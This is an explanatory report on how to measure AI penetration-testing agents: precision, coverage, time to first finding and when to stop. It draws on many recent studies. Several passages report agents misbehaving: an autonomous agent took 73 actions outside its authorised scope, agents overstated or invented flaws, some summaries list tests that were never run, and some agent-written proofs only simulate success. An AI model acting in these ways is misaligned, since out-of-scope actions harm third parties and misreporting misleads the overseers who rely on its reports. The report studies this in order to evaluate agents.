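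Other reports describe a real bug that has no effect on security. *REVELIO* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent system that looks for memory errors in C and C++ programs. On seven open-source projects, the system found 16 crashes caused by using a null pointer. The researchers filed them as ordinary bugs because such crashes seldom do serious harm. Agents also mistake the lack of a recommended protection for a vulnerability. Xiong and Zhang inspected ten cases in which agents had wrongly confirmed an alert about a web cookie. In four, the agent's only reason was that the cookie lacked an optional protective setting.

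The owner may also allow the behaviour that a report describes. If the shop's staff are allowed to open any invoice, a report that a staff account can do so is a false positive, however well the agent demonstrates it. The agent may be unable to determine this unless the team includes a written threat model in the task.

A report that overstates a flaw's severity may still describe a real flaw. *Beyond Automation* (2026), a study of people doing penetration tests with a language model's help, gives an example. A model described a suspected password-reset flaw in JumpServer, a program that controls access to servers, as account takeover, although neither the model nor the tester had shown a successful reset or a login to someone else's account. Another participant working on the same flaw told the model to state that the exploitation was incomplete, and the submitted report did so. If the lesser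 flaw turns out to be real, a report that overstated it should count as a confirmed finding at a lower severity.

The reason for each rejection is worth recording, because a single count of false reports doesn't show why they were wrong. Invented flaws suggest that the agent should have to prove its claims, while reports about permitted behaviour suggest that its instructions are incomplete.

### What "false positive rate" means

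Published studies use this term for two different quantities:

false positive rate = false reports / all harmless cases

false discovery rate = false reports / (false reports + confirmed findings) = 1 − precision

Testers can calculate a false positive rate on the OWASP Benchmark because 1,325 of its test cases are known to be safe. Open-ended tests have no known number of safe cases, so most published figures for agents are really false discovery rates. For example, the "FP rate" of Hou and colleagues is the share of an agent's claims that were invalid.

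A false alarm rate depends heavily on its denominator. Xiong and Zhang ran the code scanner CodeQL on the OWASP Benchmark, and it raised 904 false alarms. A vendor could truthfully publish that result as 68% of the 1,325 safe cases, 40% of the cases that CodeQL flagged, or 33% of all 2,740 cases.

In the worked example, the false discovery rate after review is 25/54, or 46%. If the vendor left the six duplicates in the denominator, the rate would fall to 25/60, or 42%, with no change in the agent's behaviour.

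### Having models check the reports

Since people are slow and expensive, many developers have a model check the claims before anyone sees them. The evidence for this is mixed.

*LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared two general coding agents, five specialised systems built on language models, and four conventional scanners. On a benchmark of 265 known vulnerabilities, OpenAI's Codex found 165 with 46% precision, and Claude Code found 192 with 31% precision. These precision figures are probably too low, because the researchers counted reports as false if they matched no known flaw, without reviewing them.

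They then ran the tools on 24 live open-source projects and modules. These have no answer key, so they used Codex to label a sample of 6,442 reports as true or false, and people checked 621 of its labels and found 94% of them correct. The two agents behaved very differently:

| Agent and model | Reports | Judged false | Judged true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 44 | 9 (20%) | 35 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 131 | 103 (79%) | 28 |

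Claude Code filed three times as many reports as Codex, but fewer of them were true. Li and colleagues attribute this to Claude Code reporting suspicious code before establishing that harmful data could reach it. Codex judged its own reports, which would normally be a serious objection, but humans checked up to five reports labelled true and five labelled false per tool and project. Codex filed so few that this check should have covered nearly all of them. The agents also ran on different models, so their reporting habits may not explain the whole gap.

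Two of the specialised systems, RepoAudit and IRIS, have a language model check each candidate again before they report it. With their original models, 93% of RepoAudit's sampled reports and 98% of IRIS's were still false. This check therefore does not guarantee good precision, although the systems might have done even worse without it.

Xiong and Zhang measured the effect of such a filter more directly. They ran four conventional scanners on the OWASP Benchmark, and at least one flagged 1,303 of the 1,325 safe cases, a false positive rate of 98.3%. They then had agents decide which alerts were real. The best combination, the open-source SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4, reduced the rate to 6.3%. The same model without an agent's tools reduced it to 23%.

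The filter also wrongly dismissed 314 (22%) of the 1,411 real vulnerabilities that the agent finished checking. On these numbers, precision would rise from roughly 52% to 93%, but recall would drop to about 78%. The agent dismissed only about 1% of SQL injection flaws, but 77% of weak encryption cases and 85% of weak hashing cases. It apparently treated many of these cases as lapses in good practice rather than vulnerabilities. A team that let this filter delete alerts automatically would miss most weak cryptography flaws.

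Results on real projects varied just as much. On a sample of 50 Java alerts, OpenHands with GPT-5 removed the most false alerts, 28 of 30 in the runs it completed, but it also discarded 12 of the 18 real vulnerabilities. OpenHands with DeepSeek Chat discarded no real vulnerabilities but removed only 12 of 31 false alerts. SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 did much better on 50 alerts from recent C and C++ code, removing 21 of 22 false alerts and discarding only one of 28 real ones. When the researchers gave the same model all the files the agent had opened but let it answer only once, it removed 8 of the 22 false alerts, so the benefit came from following the code step by step. All of these models date from 2025, and the two samples are small.

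Adding reviewers helps little if they share a mistake. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a campaign in which more than 80 agents examined OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library. They endorsed a supposed padding oracle, a flaw that lets an attacker learn about an encrypted message from how a program responds to altered copies of it. Ten agents assigned to review the claim all confirmed it and gave it a CVSS severity score of 5.9. Another agent, starting without the earlier discussion, then compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. The two cases with a wrong key returned identical values, so an attacker would have had no difference to observe. All the reviewers had relied on the same false assumption about what happens when a message's padding looks valid.

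Ten reviewers who each have an independent 20% chance of being wrong would all be wrong about once in ten million cases. But if they all rely on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, they could all be wrong one time in five. Copies of one model are closer to the second situation. Agarwal also reports a unanimous error in the other direction, in which the agents rejected a real flaw in lcms2, a colour-management library, because triggering it seemed to require a 174 MB file. An agent with a different task found that 4.8 KB was enough, and the flaw received a CVE number. This was one person's campaign, and Agarwal did not test the parts of the method separately, so it is better evidence that agents who agree can be wrong than of how often they are.

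### Requiring a working proof

A practical test settled the OpenSSL case when argument had not. Hou and colleagues designed Revelio to require such a test. An inexpensive model first reads the code and lists possible memory errors. A stronger model then tries to write an input that triggers each one. Revelio reports a flaw only if that input makes a sanitizer raise an alarm when the program runs again in a fresh process, regardless of whether the model says it succeeded.

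The researchers compared Revelio with three general agents on 100 projects from CyberGym, telling each system which file contained the known flaw:

| System | Claims | Invalid claims | Known flaws found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revelio | 175 | 0% | 69% |
| Claude Code | 107 | 49% | 53% |
| Codex | 97 | 60% | 39% |
| Sorcar | 43 | 28% | 31% |

Revelio had no invalid claims partly because of how Hou and colleagues defined validity. They counted a claim as valid if its proof passed a sanitizer check, and Revelio does not report claims that fail one. When another agent reported a real flaw with a broken proof, the claim counted as invalid. This may help explain why Codex did worst here, even though it was so careful in the study by Li and colleagues.

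A smaller experiment used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, throughout, so it is a fairer test of what the proof requirement adds. When the prompt only described the procedure and asked for a list of suspected flaws first, 31% of the agent's claims were invalid and it found 60% of the known flaws. When software enforced the procedure, none of the claims were invalid and the agent found 80% of the known flaws. The software also forced the agent to go through the code file by file, so the proofs may have little to do with why it found more flaws.

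A proof that appears to work may not demonstrate the reported vulnerability. *From Runnable to Verifiable* (Chen, 2026) reran a published collection of 102 cases in which AI systems had tried to reproduce known vulnerabilities. Of the 30 proofs that appeared to work and could be tested against a patched version, 20 still signalled success there. Some of those results may be due to faulty patched versions, since a few of these versions came from old software sources that did not contain the fix. But 7 of 19 proofs also signalled success on harmless input. One of them, whose code contained the comment "simulate vulnerability", crashed OpenSSL by passing an empty value to one of its functions, which also crashes the patched version.

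The success checks built into these proofs were also poor. They recognised 60% of the real successes and wrongly reported success in 55% of the other cases. Chen calls the results exploratory, and most come from that one collection. Agarwal saw a similar failure when a proof for wolfSSL, another cryptographic library, detected its own calculation instead of a leak from the library.

A team can guard against this by running each proof on harmless input and on a version without the flaw. No patched version exists yet for a newly discovered vulnerability, so someone would have to write a trial fix first. *Antiproof* (2026), which describes another system that generates proofs, warns that a test can wrongly pass or wrongly fail when the environment cannot accurately reproduce special hardware or a third-party login service. The system's developers therefore review the environments and the success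 checks by hand.

A flaw can be proven real and still not matter to the software's owner. On the seven open-source projects, Hou and colleagues reported 19 vulnerabilities to the maintainers and set aside the 16 null-pointer crashes. Revelio's precision there was 100% if every reproducible crash counts as a confirmed finding, but at most 54% (19/35) if only those with a plausible effect on security count. Choosing between these figures means deciding which attackers the software has to withstand and how much harm a crash would do, which Hou and colleagues still leave to people.

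A missing proof does not show that a report is false, either. Revelio missed 31% of the known flaws in CyberGym, and it works only for errors that a sanitizer can detect. No comparable automatic check exists for most mistakes in business rules, such as a shop accepting the same discount code twice. Counting every unproven report as false would understate an agent's precision for these flaws. It is better to list unproven reports separately until someone has examined them, and to publish precision twice, once counting them all as false and once leaving them out.

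## How much of the scope the agent covers

Coverage is how much of the scope the agent examined and what share of the problems there it found. Checking which reports are true doesn't measure coverage, because the agent can't report problems in places it never looked. A team with good logs can measure what the agent examined on any system. To measure what it missed, the team needs a full list of the problems in the system, or at least an estimate of how many there are.

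### Four layers of coverage

A team can log coverage in four layers:

- Hosts or files reached: the machines that answered the agent's traffic, or the source files it opened. Network logs and the scaffold's record of file reads supply this.
- Entry points exercised: the pages, form fields and program interfaces through which outside input enters the system. The team lists them in advance and compares the list with the server's access log. It should list an entry point once for each kind of user, because an invoice page can be safe against visitors and unsafe against other customers.
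- Weakness classes tested: the types of flaw that the agent tried at each entry point. The evidence is a request that could have revealed the flaw. Loading the page is not enough.
- Vulnerabilities found: recall against the answer key.

The logs should come from the network, the target or the tools, since an agent's summary may list tests that it never ran. PentestGPT, an open-source agent studied in *Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues, 2026), has a safeguard against this. The software that controls its current version accepts an observation only if it is an exact excerpt from real command or tool output.

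Suppose the online shop runs on 5 hosts and has 120 entry points. The team wants to test each entry point for 6 classes of weakness, which makes 720 combinations. One run might look like this:

| Layer | In scope | Covered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts reached | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| Entry points exercised | 120 | 66 | 55% |
| Combinations of entry point and weakness class tested | 720 | 132 | 18% |
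| Known vulnerabilities found | 40 | 10 | 25% |

The agent tested the 66 entry points it used only for SQL injection and cross-site scripting, which plants code that runs in another user's browser. It never logged in as a second customer, so it could not have found the invoice flaw or most other missing permission checks. The vendor could still truthfully write that the agent tested every host. Some of the 720 combinations make no sense, such as SQL injection on a page that takes no input, and the team should remove those before the run.

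Real agents also reach parts of the scope without examining them. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026) reports on four models, each run 100 times against a server with three vulnerable services. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite listed the files on the file server in 85 runs but read the passwords stored there in 2. qwen2.5-coder:14b, a small model run locally, listed the files in 79 runs and read the passwords in 60. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are out of date.

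An agent can also report many findings in a small part of the scope. *Beyond Automation* includes one autonomous run of Claude Code with the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, in a test network where only the outermost zone was reachable from outside. The agent made 22 findings, while human testers without AI averaged 5.6 in the same time. But it never gained access to an internal machine, although 13 of 20 testers using the same model did. The study therefore reports breadth, the number of machines with at least one finding, separately from the number of findings.

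Conde and colleagues measure variety by counting the distinct CWE types among an agent's confirmed findings, and Claude Code covered the most types. This count is useful but doesn't replace a log of what the agent tested. If an agent properly checks every page of a site for SQL injection and the site has none, those checks add nothing to the count.

### Weighting recall by severity

Plain recall treats a trivial flaw and a disastrous one alike. A weighted version uses points:

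severity-weighted recall = points for the vulnerabilities found / points for all vulnerabilities in the key

Suppose the 40 entries in the key and the agent's 24 confirmed findings break down as follows. Conde and colleagues use the first scale, and the second comes from *Beyond Automation*.

| Severity | In the key | Found | Points each, first scale | Points each, second scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
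| Critical | 4 | 1 | 50 | 8 |
| High | 10 | 4 | 30 | 5 |
| Medium | 16 | 11 | 15 | 3 |
| Low | 10 | 8 | 3 | 2 |

Plain recall is 60%. Weighted recall is 47% (359/770) on the first scale and 51% (77/150) on the second. Both are lower because the agent did worse on the flaws that matter most, but the size of the drop depends on a fairly arbitrary choice of points. A team should choose the scale before the first run. It should probably also report recall for critical flaws separately. Here, that recall is one in four.

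### When the agent finds nothing

When an agent finds no vulnerabilities, the system may be secure or the agent may have tested very little of it. The team can't tell which without a log of the entry points and weakness classes the agent tested.

Even a thorough search leaves some doubt, because an agent can test for a flaw and miss it. Suppose a team thinks there is an even chance that its payment service has a serious flaw, and that the agent finds 60% of such flaws on test targets. If the agent then reports nothing, the chance that the flaw exists falls from 50% to

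(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) ≈ 29%

With an agent that finds only 25% of such flaws, it falls to 43%, so the team has learned very little. The calculation assumes that the agent does as well on the payment service as on the test targets, which may be optimistic.

The same question arises with fuzzers, tools that feed huge numbers of random inputs to a program. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, ran the fuzzer AFL on the image library libjpeg-turbo for a week and saw no crash. To estimate the chance that the next input would cause one, Böhme counted the paths through the program that only one input had taken. After 24 hours and about 125 million inputs, there were 95 such paths. By a standard estimate, the chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore 95 in 125 million, or less than one in a million, and the chance of a new kind of crash could be no higher. This estimate covers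 only the inputs that AFL can generate. An agent makes too few attempts to support such a low estimate, but a team can count the agent's rare findings in a similar way.

### Adding up repeated runs

An agent that misses a flaw in one run may find it in the next, so Conde and colleagues also scored their three runs of each configuration as one campaign, counting each vulnerability once. Combining the runs nearly doubled the recall of Strix with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Strix also stayed comparatively precise, which gave it the highest cumulative F0.5 of any configuration. When PentAGI used the same model, its false reports grew faster than its confirmed findings. Its precision fell so far that its campaign F0.5 was lower than its single-run average, and on two of the three targets its F1 was lower too.

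Precision tends to fall when a team merges runs, because a target has a limited number of real flaws but an agent can report any number of false ones. Suppose each run yields 20 confirmed findings and 5 false reports, a precision of 80%. The confirmed findings overlap, so three runs might give 30 distinct ones. If the 15 false reports are all different, the merged results have a precision of 30/45, or 67%.

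The scoring rule may exaggerate the effect. Under Conde and colleagues' matching rules, an agent that makes the same mistake in three runs appears to get three false positives, though a reviewer would need to investigate the mistake only once. Strix also had more room to improve than PentAGI, since its recall in single runs was about 17 points lower.

An agent whose behaviour varies more doesn't necessarily cover more of the scope. In Erdem's study, GPT-4o-mini followed 98 different sequences of attack phases in 100 runs, while Gemini followed 48. Yet Gemini exploited all three services in 85 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 56. Measuring coverage precisely takes many runs. Even with 100, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way.

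### Estimating what every run missed

Ecologists who survey a forest also want to know how many species they failed to see. One of their methods, the Chao1 estimator, works from the rare species:

estimated total = found + f1² / (2 × f2)

A team can estimate the total number of vulnerabilities the way ecologists estimate the number of species, by adding f1²/(2 × f2) to the number of distinct findings, where f1 is the number found exactly once and f2 the number found exactly twice. Suppose the team merges several runs and has 30 distinct confirmed findings, of which 12 turned up once and 6 turned up twice. The estimate is 30 + 144/12 = 42, so the agent has probably missed at least 12.

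Chao1 is meant for counts of individual animals, whereas each run shows only whether a flaw was found. For such data, *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality* (Chao and Colwell, 2017) describes a variant called Chao2, which multiplies the added term by (T − 1)/T, where T is the number of runs. With Chao2, the estimate in the example is 38 for three runs and 40.8 for ten.

The reasoning behind the figure of 38 goes roughly like this:

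1. Three runs produced 12 findings that turned up only once, or 4 per run. A fourth run should therefore add about 4 new findings.
2. From the ratio of findings seen twice to findings seen once, a flaw that turned up once has about a 50% chance of turning up in any given run: (2 × 6) / (2 × 12).
3. Flaws that no run found are presumably at least as hard to find, so each has at most a 50% chance.
4. For a fourth run to produce 4 new findings, there must be at least 4/0.5 = 8 flaws still to find, which makes 38 in total.

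The steps are approximate for so few runs, but Chao's original proof reaches the same bound for the expected counts without these steps. In this example, Chao and Colwell's formula gives a wide 95% confidence interval, from 32 to 61. Another of their formulas suggests the team would need about four more runs to find 95% of the estimated 38.

The estimate assumes that the runs are independent and that a given flaw has the same chance of turning up in each, so the team can't change the model, the prompt or the target halfway through. Some flaws may be harder to find than others, but the estimate is close to the true total only if the rarest ones are about equally hard to find. The counts must also include only confirmed findings. If 4 of the 12 findings that turned up once are false, removing them lowers the estimate for three runs from 38 to about 30.

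A more basic limit is that the agent may have no chance of finding some flaws. Runs of one model all miss these flaws because they share the same training, tools and instructions. Flaws that appear in no run don't affect f1 or f2, so the estimate is a lower bound that covers only what this agent could find with enough attempts.

In Erdem's data, over 100 runs each, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini never tried passwords from the file server on that server's remote login, whereas qwen did so in 57 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 49. More runs of Claude or Gemini would probably not have added coverage. The scaffold may explain the difference, since it trimmed the conversation for every model except qwen, and GPT-4o-mini took more steps per run than the other models.

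People who work with the same model may also miss the same things it misses. In *Beyond Automation*, 20 testers using one model together made 104 distinct findings but missed 16 that testers without AI made, including 11 of high or critical severity. Any two groups of 20 would differ somewhat by chance, but testers using the model also tended to follow similar paths. A team can look for such gaps by adding a run with a different model, or a human tester, and examining the findings that only the added run or tester made.

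Software engineers have used estimates of this kind since at least the 1990s. According to *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models*, Eick and colleagues first borrowed the method from biology to predict how many defects an inspection of a software design had missed. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) compares several versions and recommends combining one that allows some defects to be harder to find than others with another estimator, the jackknife. In *Reachable Coverage*, Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023) stress that the limit described above also applies to fuzzing, because a fuzzer cannot find bugs in code it cannot reach.

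The "lower bound" can also come out too high. After 12 hours on libjpeg-turbo, AFL had found 4,944 paths, and the estimated total from Böhme's counts was about 6,370. After a week and 15 times as many inputs, the estimate had fallen to 5,408. *Better Distributional Fit Does Not Improve Reachable Coverage Estimation in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that existing estimators are often unstable and too high. In a workshop paper, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues attribute the problem to feedback. Modern fuzzers choose new inputs based on what earlier ones reached, so the inputs are not independent samples. An agent also adapts within a run, but separate runs from a clean start should be less affected. If the agent carried notes from one run to the next, the problem would return.

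### Testing a coverage memory

Notes on what the agent has already examined might keep it from repeating work within a single run. PentestGPT's planner receives only a limited summary of the run so far, and the tool's maintainers suspected that the planner repeats work when the summary no longer includes older results. As a remedy, Lovelace and colleagues tested a set of text files that recorded what the agent had examined. The files were empty at the start of each run, and the planner could read them before choosing its next task.

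They ran the current version of PentestGPT with Claude Opus 4.8 on three public practice machines, with and without the notes:

| Target | Runs without / with notes | Average planning decisions without / with | Average cost without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metasploitable 2 | 3 / 2 | 3.0 / 3.0 | $0.82 / $0.79 |
| Bob | 3 / 3 | 9.3 / 9.0 | $5.99 / $5.98 |
| Tr0ll | 3 / 3 | 9.0 / 6.3 | $3.60 / $3.04 |

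All 17 runs succeeded, so there were no failures for the notes to prevent. No run repeated a task with the same objective, which was the problem the notes were meant to solve. The improvement on Tr0ll may be chance, since the cost of runs without notes on Bob ranged from $1.84 to $10.28.

The researchers also tested notes on an older version of PentestGPT with the open-weight model Kimi K2.5, in five runs on Metasploitable 2 with notes and five without. The average number of steps was 2.4 with or without notes, but the model took almost three times as long to reason at each step when it kept notes (287 seconds instead of 99), because it had to write them itself. The current version copies observations into the notes automatically.

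The agent failed differently on Enigma, a harder machine. Lovelace and colleagues ran it three times with Claude Opus 5 and no notes, and each run used up its 60 planning decisions without breaking in. Almost all of the 56 to 59 tasks in each run listed or tested parts of the target, and in two of the runs the agent never attempted exploitation. It returned to the machine's two exposed services 20 to 25 times per run, each time with a new objective, so it had not forgotten its earlier work. It kept dividing the same services into smaller pieces, so a log of these runs would contain many tests but no findings.

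The experiment gives no reason to expect a coverage memory to help, but it is only weak evidence that one doesn't. Enigma would be a better test, but nobody in the study ran it with the notes on.

### Runs that stop early

Coverage also suffers when a run ends too soon, and a team needs to know why it ended. In Erdem's tests, the small qwen model reported the job complete in 52 of its 100 runs before it had exploited all three services, even though its instructions listed the phases to go through. GPT-4o-mini ran out of its 25 permitted steps in 23 runs. A higher step limit might have helped GPT-4o-mini, but qwen used only about 12 steps on average.

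Claude Sonnet 4 exploited all three services in 61 of 100 runs. The other 39 were cut short because Anthropic's servers were overloaded, so reporting a 61% success rate would count an outage as the agent's failure. An earlier draft of the study made a similar mistake by recording the server errors as refusals by the model.

A team should log the reason for every stop and repeat the runs that an outage interrupted. Mixing complete and interrupted runs would distort an estimate of what the agent missed, since a flaw is less likely to turn up in a short run. If an agent gives up too soon, the scaffold could compare the log with the list of entry points and send the agent back to work until it has tested the important ones.

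### Staying within scope

An agent that leaves the authorised scope may disrupt systems whose owners never agreed to a test, and its operator may be breaking the law. Good coverage does not offset this, so out-of-scope actions need a separate count with its own limit, normally zero. If a team only subtracted points for them, an agent with enough findings could still pass after attacking somebody else's machine.

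*Beyond Automation* used logs and screen recordings to count actions outside the permitted scope. The autonomous agent took 73, in the same run in which it reached no internal machines. A scan of an entire forbidden network counts as one action, so the number of machines affected could be much higher. Of the 20 human testers who used the model, 15 also left the scope at least once, compared with 2 of the 20 who worked without it. The testers with the model took 505 out-of-scope actions in total, and four people accounted for 87% of them.

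The study's survey of practitioners suggests that straying beyond the scope or safety limits becomes a more common problem as the model gets more autonomy. Of the 60 respondents who mainly give the model a whole goal to pursue, 43% named this as one of their most frequent problems, compared with one of the 18 who mainly use it for small tasks. One respondent said that the limits may get lost when the software compresses the conversation in long sessions, and that the model may not follow them consistently even when they remain.

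A rule in the prompt works only if the model follows it. *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (dos Santos, 2026) describes a tool that checks every action in code before running it. The tool compares each action with a signed authorisation that lists the permitted hosts, web addresses and kinds of action, and the period of the test. Nothing can widen this authorisation during a run. The tool records each permitted and blocked action in a log that reveals later edits. The paper's case study compares ways of judging findings, so it does not test how well the scope check works.

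Even when a check blocks actions outside the scope, a team should count the blocked attempts as well as the completed ones. An agent that made 73 blocked attempts would have done no harm outside the scope in that test, but it would be unsafe to run anywhere the check was missing or misconfigured.

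## Time to the first finding and the pace after it

Time to first finding is how long a team waits for an agent's first result. The figure depends on which event stops the clock and on whether set-up counts. A run on the online shop, after six hours of set-up, might go like this:

| Event | From the start of the run | Including set-up |
|---|---|---|
| The agent files its first report, which reviewers later reject | 20 minutes | 6 hours 20 minutes |
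| It files the first report that reviewers later confirm, a minor flaw | 1 hour | 7 hours |
| It files the first serious report that reviewers later confirm, the invoice flaw | 4 hours | 10 hours |
| A reviewer finishes confirming the invoice flaw | 28 hours | 34 hours |

The 20-minute figure, which a vendor could truthfully advertise, is nearly worthless because any agent can file something quickly. The third row is the best for comparing agents because it doesn't depend on how busy the reviewers were. The last row matters most to the team, which doesn't know it has anything to fix until someone has confirmed the flaw.

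The gap between the last two rows can be large, and a faster agent would not shorten the part that depends on people. In early 2026 Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 search the Firefox browser, and the model reported a memory flaw after twenty minutes. Three researchers then checked the flaw before filing it with Mozilla, Firefox's developer. By the time they filed it, the model had produced fifty more inputs that crashed the program. Mozilla had to pull in several engineering teams, and one of its staff compared the effort to an incident response, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026).

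Set-up time belongs in the time to the first finding because it varies so much. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes a contest of 20 puzzles that AI agents entered alongside human teams. The makers of one agent, CAI, had spent about 500 developer-hours on its scaffold. Another entrant spent 17 hours, mostly adapting existing tools. Both agents solved 19 puzzles. A team that buys a finished product avoids most of this work but still has to arrange accounts, permissions and a test copy. The team could report the first run with set-up time and later runs without it.

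Both sides of a comparison also need to start from the same point. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* acknowledges that its highest-scoring professional progressed faster because they had explored the outside of the network before receiving a machine to work on.

### Runs that never find anything

Suppose a team runs an agent ten times on the same target and stops each run after 24 hours. Seven runs make their first confirmed finding after 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 12 hours, and the other three make none in the time allowed. The mean time for the seven successful runs is about 4.7 hours, but it leaves out the three worst runs.

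The restricted mean counts each unsuccessful run at the full 24 hours:

(33 + 3 × 24) / 10 = 10.5 hours

The restricted mean is the average time that a run spends searching before it succeeds or hits the cap. It depends on the cap, so two agents need the same cap for a fair comparison. With a cap of 48 hours and the same three failures, the restricted mean would be 17.7 hours.

A Kaplan-Meier curve shows more than either average. It plots the share of runs that still have no finding at each point in time:

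S(t) = the product of (1 − d/n) over every time up to t at which a run succeeds

Here d is the number of runs that succeed at that time, and n is the number still searching just before it.

| Hour | Still searching (n) | Succeed (d) | Share without a finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 9 | 2 | 70% |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 6 | 1 | 50% |
| 8 | 5 | 1 | 40% |
| 12 | 4 | 1 | 30% |

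The curve stays at 30% from hour 12 to hour 24, and the area under it is the restricted mean, 10.5 hours. With only ten runs, seven of them successful, the agent's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%.

Simple counting would give the same curve when all runs are complete, but the formula is useful when something interrupts a run. Suppose an outage had ended one of the three unsuccessful runs at hour 4. Nobody would know when, or whether, that run would have succeeded. Statisticians call this right-censoring. *Too much information* (2022), a study of programs that solve logic problems, treats solver runs that the researchers stopped early as right-censored. The interrupted run counts in n until hour 4 and then drops out. At hour 5, one of the five remaining runs succeeds, so the share without a finding falls to 48%, and by hour 12 it is 24%.

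This is reasonable for an outage, which has nothing to do with how well the run was going. But if an agent gives up at hour 4, its run should stay in the count as unsuccessful until the cap, because otherwise quitting would improve the agent's measured performance.

Fuzzing researchers already work like this. *Magma* (2020), a benchmark of known bugs, repeats each trial ten times and uses Kaplan-Meier curves for the time to each bug. It records when the fuzzer reaches the faulty code separately from when it triggers the bug, and *FirmReBugger* (2026) does the same for device firmware. Recording both times would help with agents too, because an agent that opens the invoice page in the first minute and reports the flaw six hours later has a different problem from one that takes six hours to find the page. *Make out like a (Multi-Armed) Bandit* (2023) compares fuzzers using restricted means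 over ten 72-hour campaigns and the log-rank test, which checks whether two survival curves differ by more than chance would explain. It marks bugs that a fuzzer never found with a separate symbol, because "72 hours" could also mean a bug found at the last moment.

The cost of a finding should also include failed runs. Anthropic said that the run in which Claude Mythos Preview found a bug in the operating system OpenBSD cost under $50. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, stress that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The whole campaign took a thousand runs, cost just under $20,000 and produced "several dozen" findings. If "several dozen" means 24 to 48, each finding cost about $417 to $833, not counting any human checking.

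### Discovery curves

A discovery curve plots the running total of findings against time. It is best to draw separate lines for confirmed findings and false reports, and to repeat the plot with cost on the horizontal axis. Plotting against time alone makes an agent that runs many copies at once look better than it is.

Conde and colleagues drew such curves for Claude Code on their three targets. Confirmed findings grew roughly linearly on average, most smoothly on the mock bank. False reports grew more erratically. On PayGoat, a target with 28 known vulnerabilities, the third run accumulated false reports quickly in its second half while confirmed findings levelled off, and something similar happened late in the second run. Stopping those two runs early would have avoided many false reports and lost few real findings.

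The straight lines elsewhere suggest that the agent usually stopped before it ran out of flaws to find. That fits the large gains in recall from merging several runs. But the curves cover only nine runs of one agent, and the time of each finding comes from the agent's own record.

A single hourly rate can hide all this. In the comparison with professionals, OpenAI's Codex made four valid findings and stopped in under 20 minutes, a rate of more than 12 an hour. The better configuration of ARTEMIS, the researchers' own agent, made nine valid findings in ten hours, or less than one an hour. But ARTEMIS found more than twice as many vulnerabilities and had a severity score of 54, against 26 for Codex. The professionals submitted findings throughout their time.

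### When to stop

A run is worth continuing as long as the next hour should yield more than it costs:

expected confirmed findings × value of each > running cost + expected reports × cost of checking each

Suppose a confirmed finding is worth $500 to the team, checking a report costs $100 and the agent costs $20 an hour to run.

| Hour | New confirmed findings | New false reports | Value minus cost |
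|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | $2,280 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | $1,480 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | $580 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | −$120 |
| 5 | 0 | 6 | −$620 |

The best time to stop is after hour 3. A team that counted only the agent's bill would continue through hour 4, because it would seem to get $500 of value for $20.

Nobody knows how many findings the next hour will bring, and the latest hour is a noisy guide. If an agent makes one confirmed finding an hour on average, at random times, 37% of hours will have none. Three empty hours in a row have only about a 5% chance, so they are better evidence that the pace has dropped. Past spending is not a reliable guide either. *Multi-Agent Penetration Testing AI for the Web* (2025) tested an agent on ten open-source applications at an average cost of $3.67, and some of the most expensive assessments found nothing.

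Reviewers also work more slowly than agents, so a team often can't tell during a run which of the latest reports are true. The team can more easily set a time limit before the run, using discovery curves from earlier runs on similar targets, and adjust it as reviewers confirm results.

Restarting an agent that has found nothing may produce a first finding sooner than letting it continue. If the team in the ten-run example restarted the agent after every 24 hours without a finding, seven attempts in ten would succeed and the average attempt would last 10.5 hours, so the average wait for a first finding would be 10.5/0.7 = 15 hours. If it restarted after 3 hours instead, four attempts in ten would succeed and the average attempt would last 2.6 hours, so the wait would be 2.6/0.4 = 6.5 hours. However, short attempts may never find flaws that take many steps to reach.

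The same reasoning applies to whole runs. In the earlier example of three merged runs, the team expects about four new findings from a fourth run. It can weigh them against the cost of that run and the time needed to check everything the run reports.

Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, asks when it is safe to stop a fuzzer that has found no bugs. After 100 hours of the libjpeg-turbo campaign, the chance that the next input would take a new path had fallen to about 2 in 100 million, so Böhme could expect to need roughly 50 million more inputs to find one. Whether to continue depends on how much harm a remaining bug could do, so a team testing a payment service might sensibly run the fuzzer for much longer than a team testing an internal wiki.

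### What a fast start predicts

A quick first finding shows that the agent works in this environment and that the target has at least one flaw that is easy to find. It doesn't reliably predict the total number of findings, because agents tend to find the easy flaws first. For example, Anthropic's *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025) describes a contest organised by Airbnb in which Claude solved 13 of 30 challenges within an hour and was in fourth place. Over the next two days it solved two more and finished 39th.

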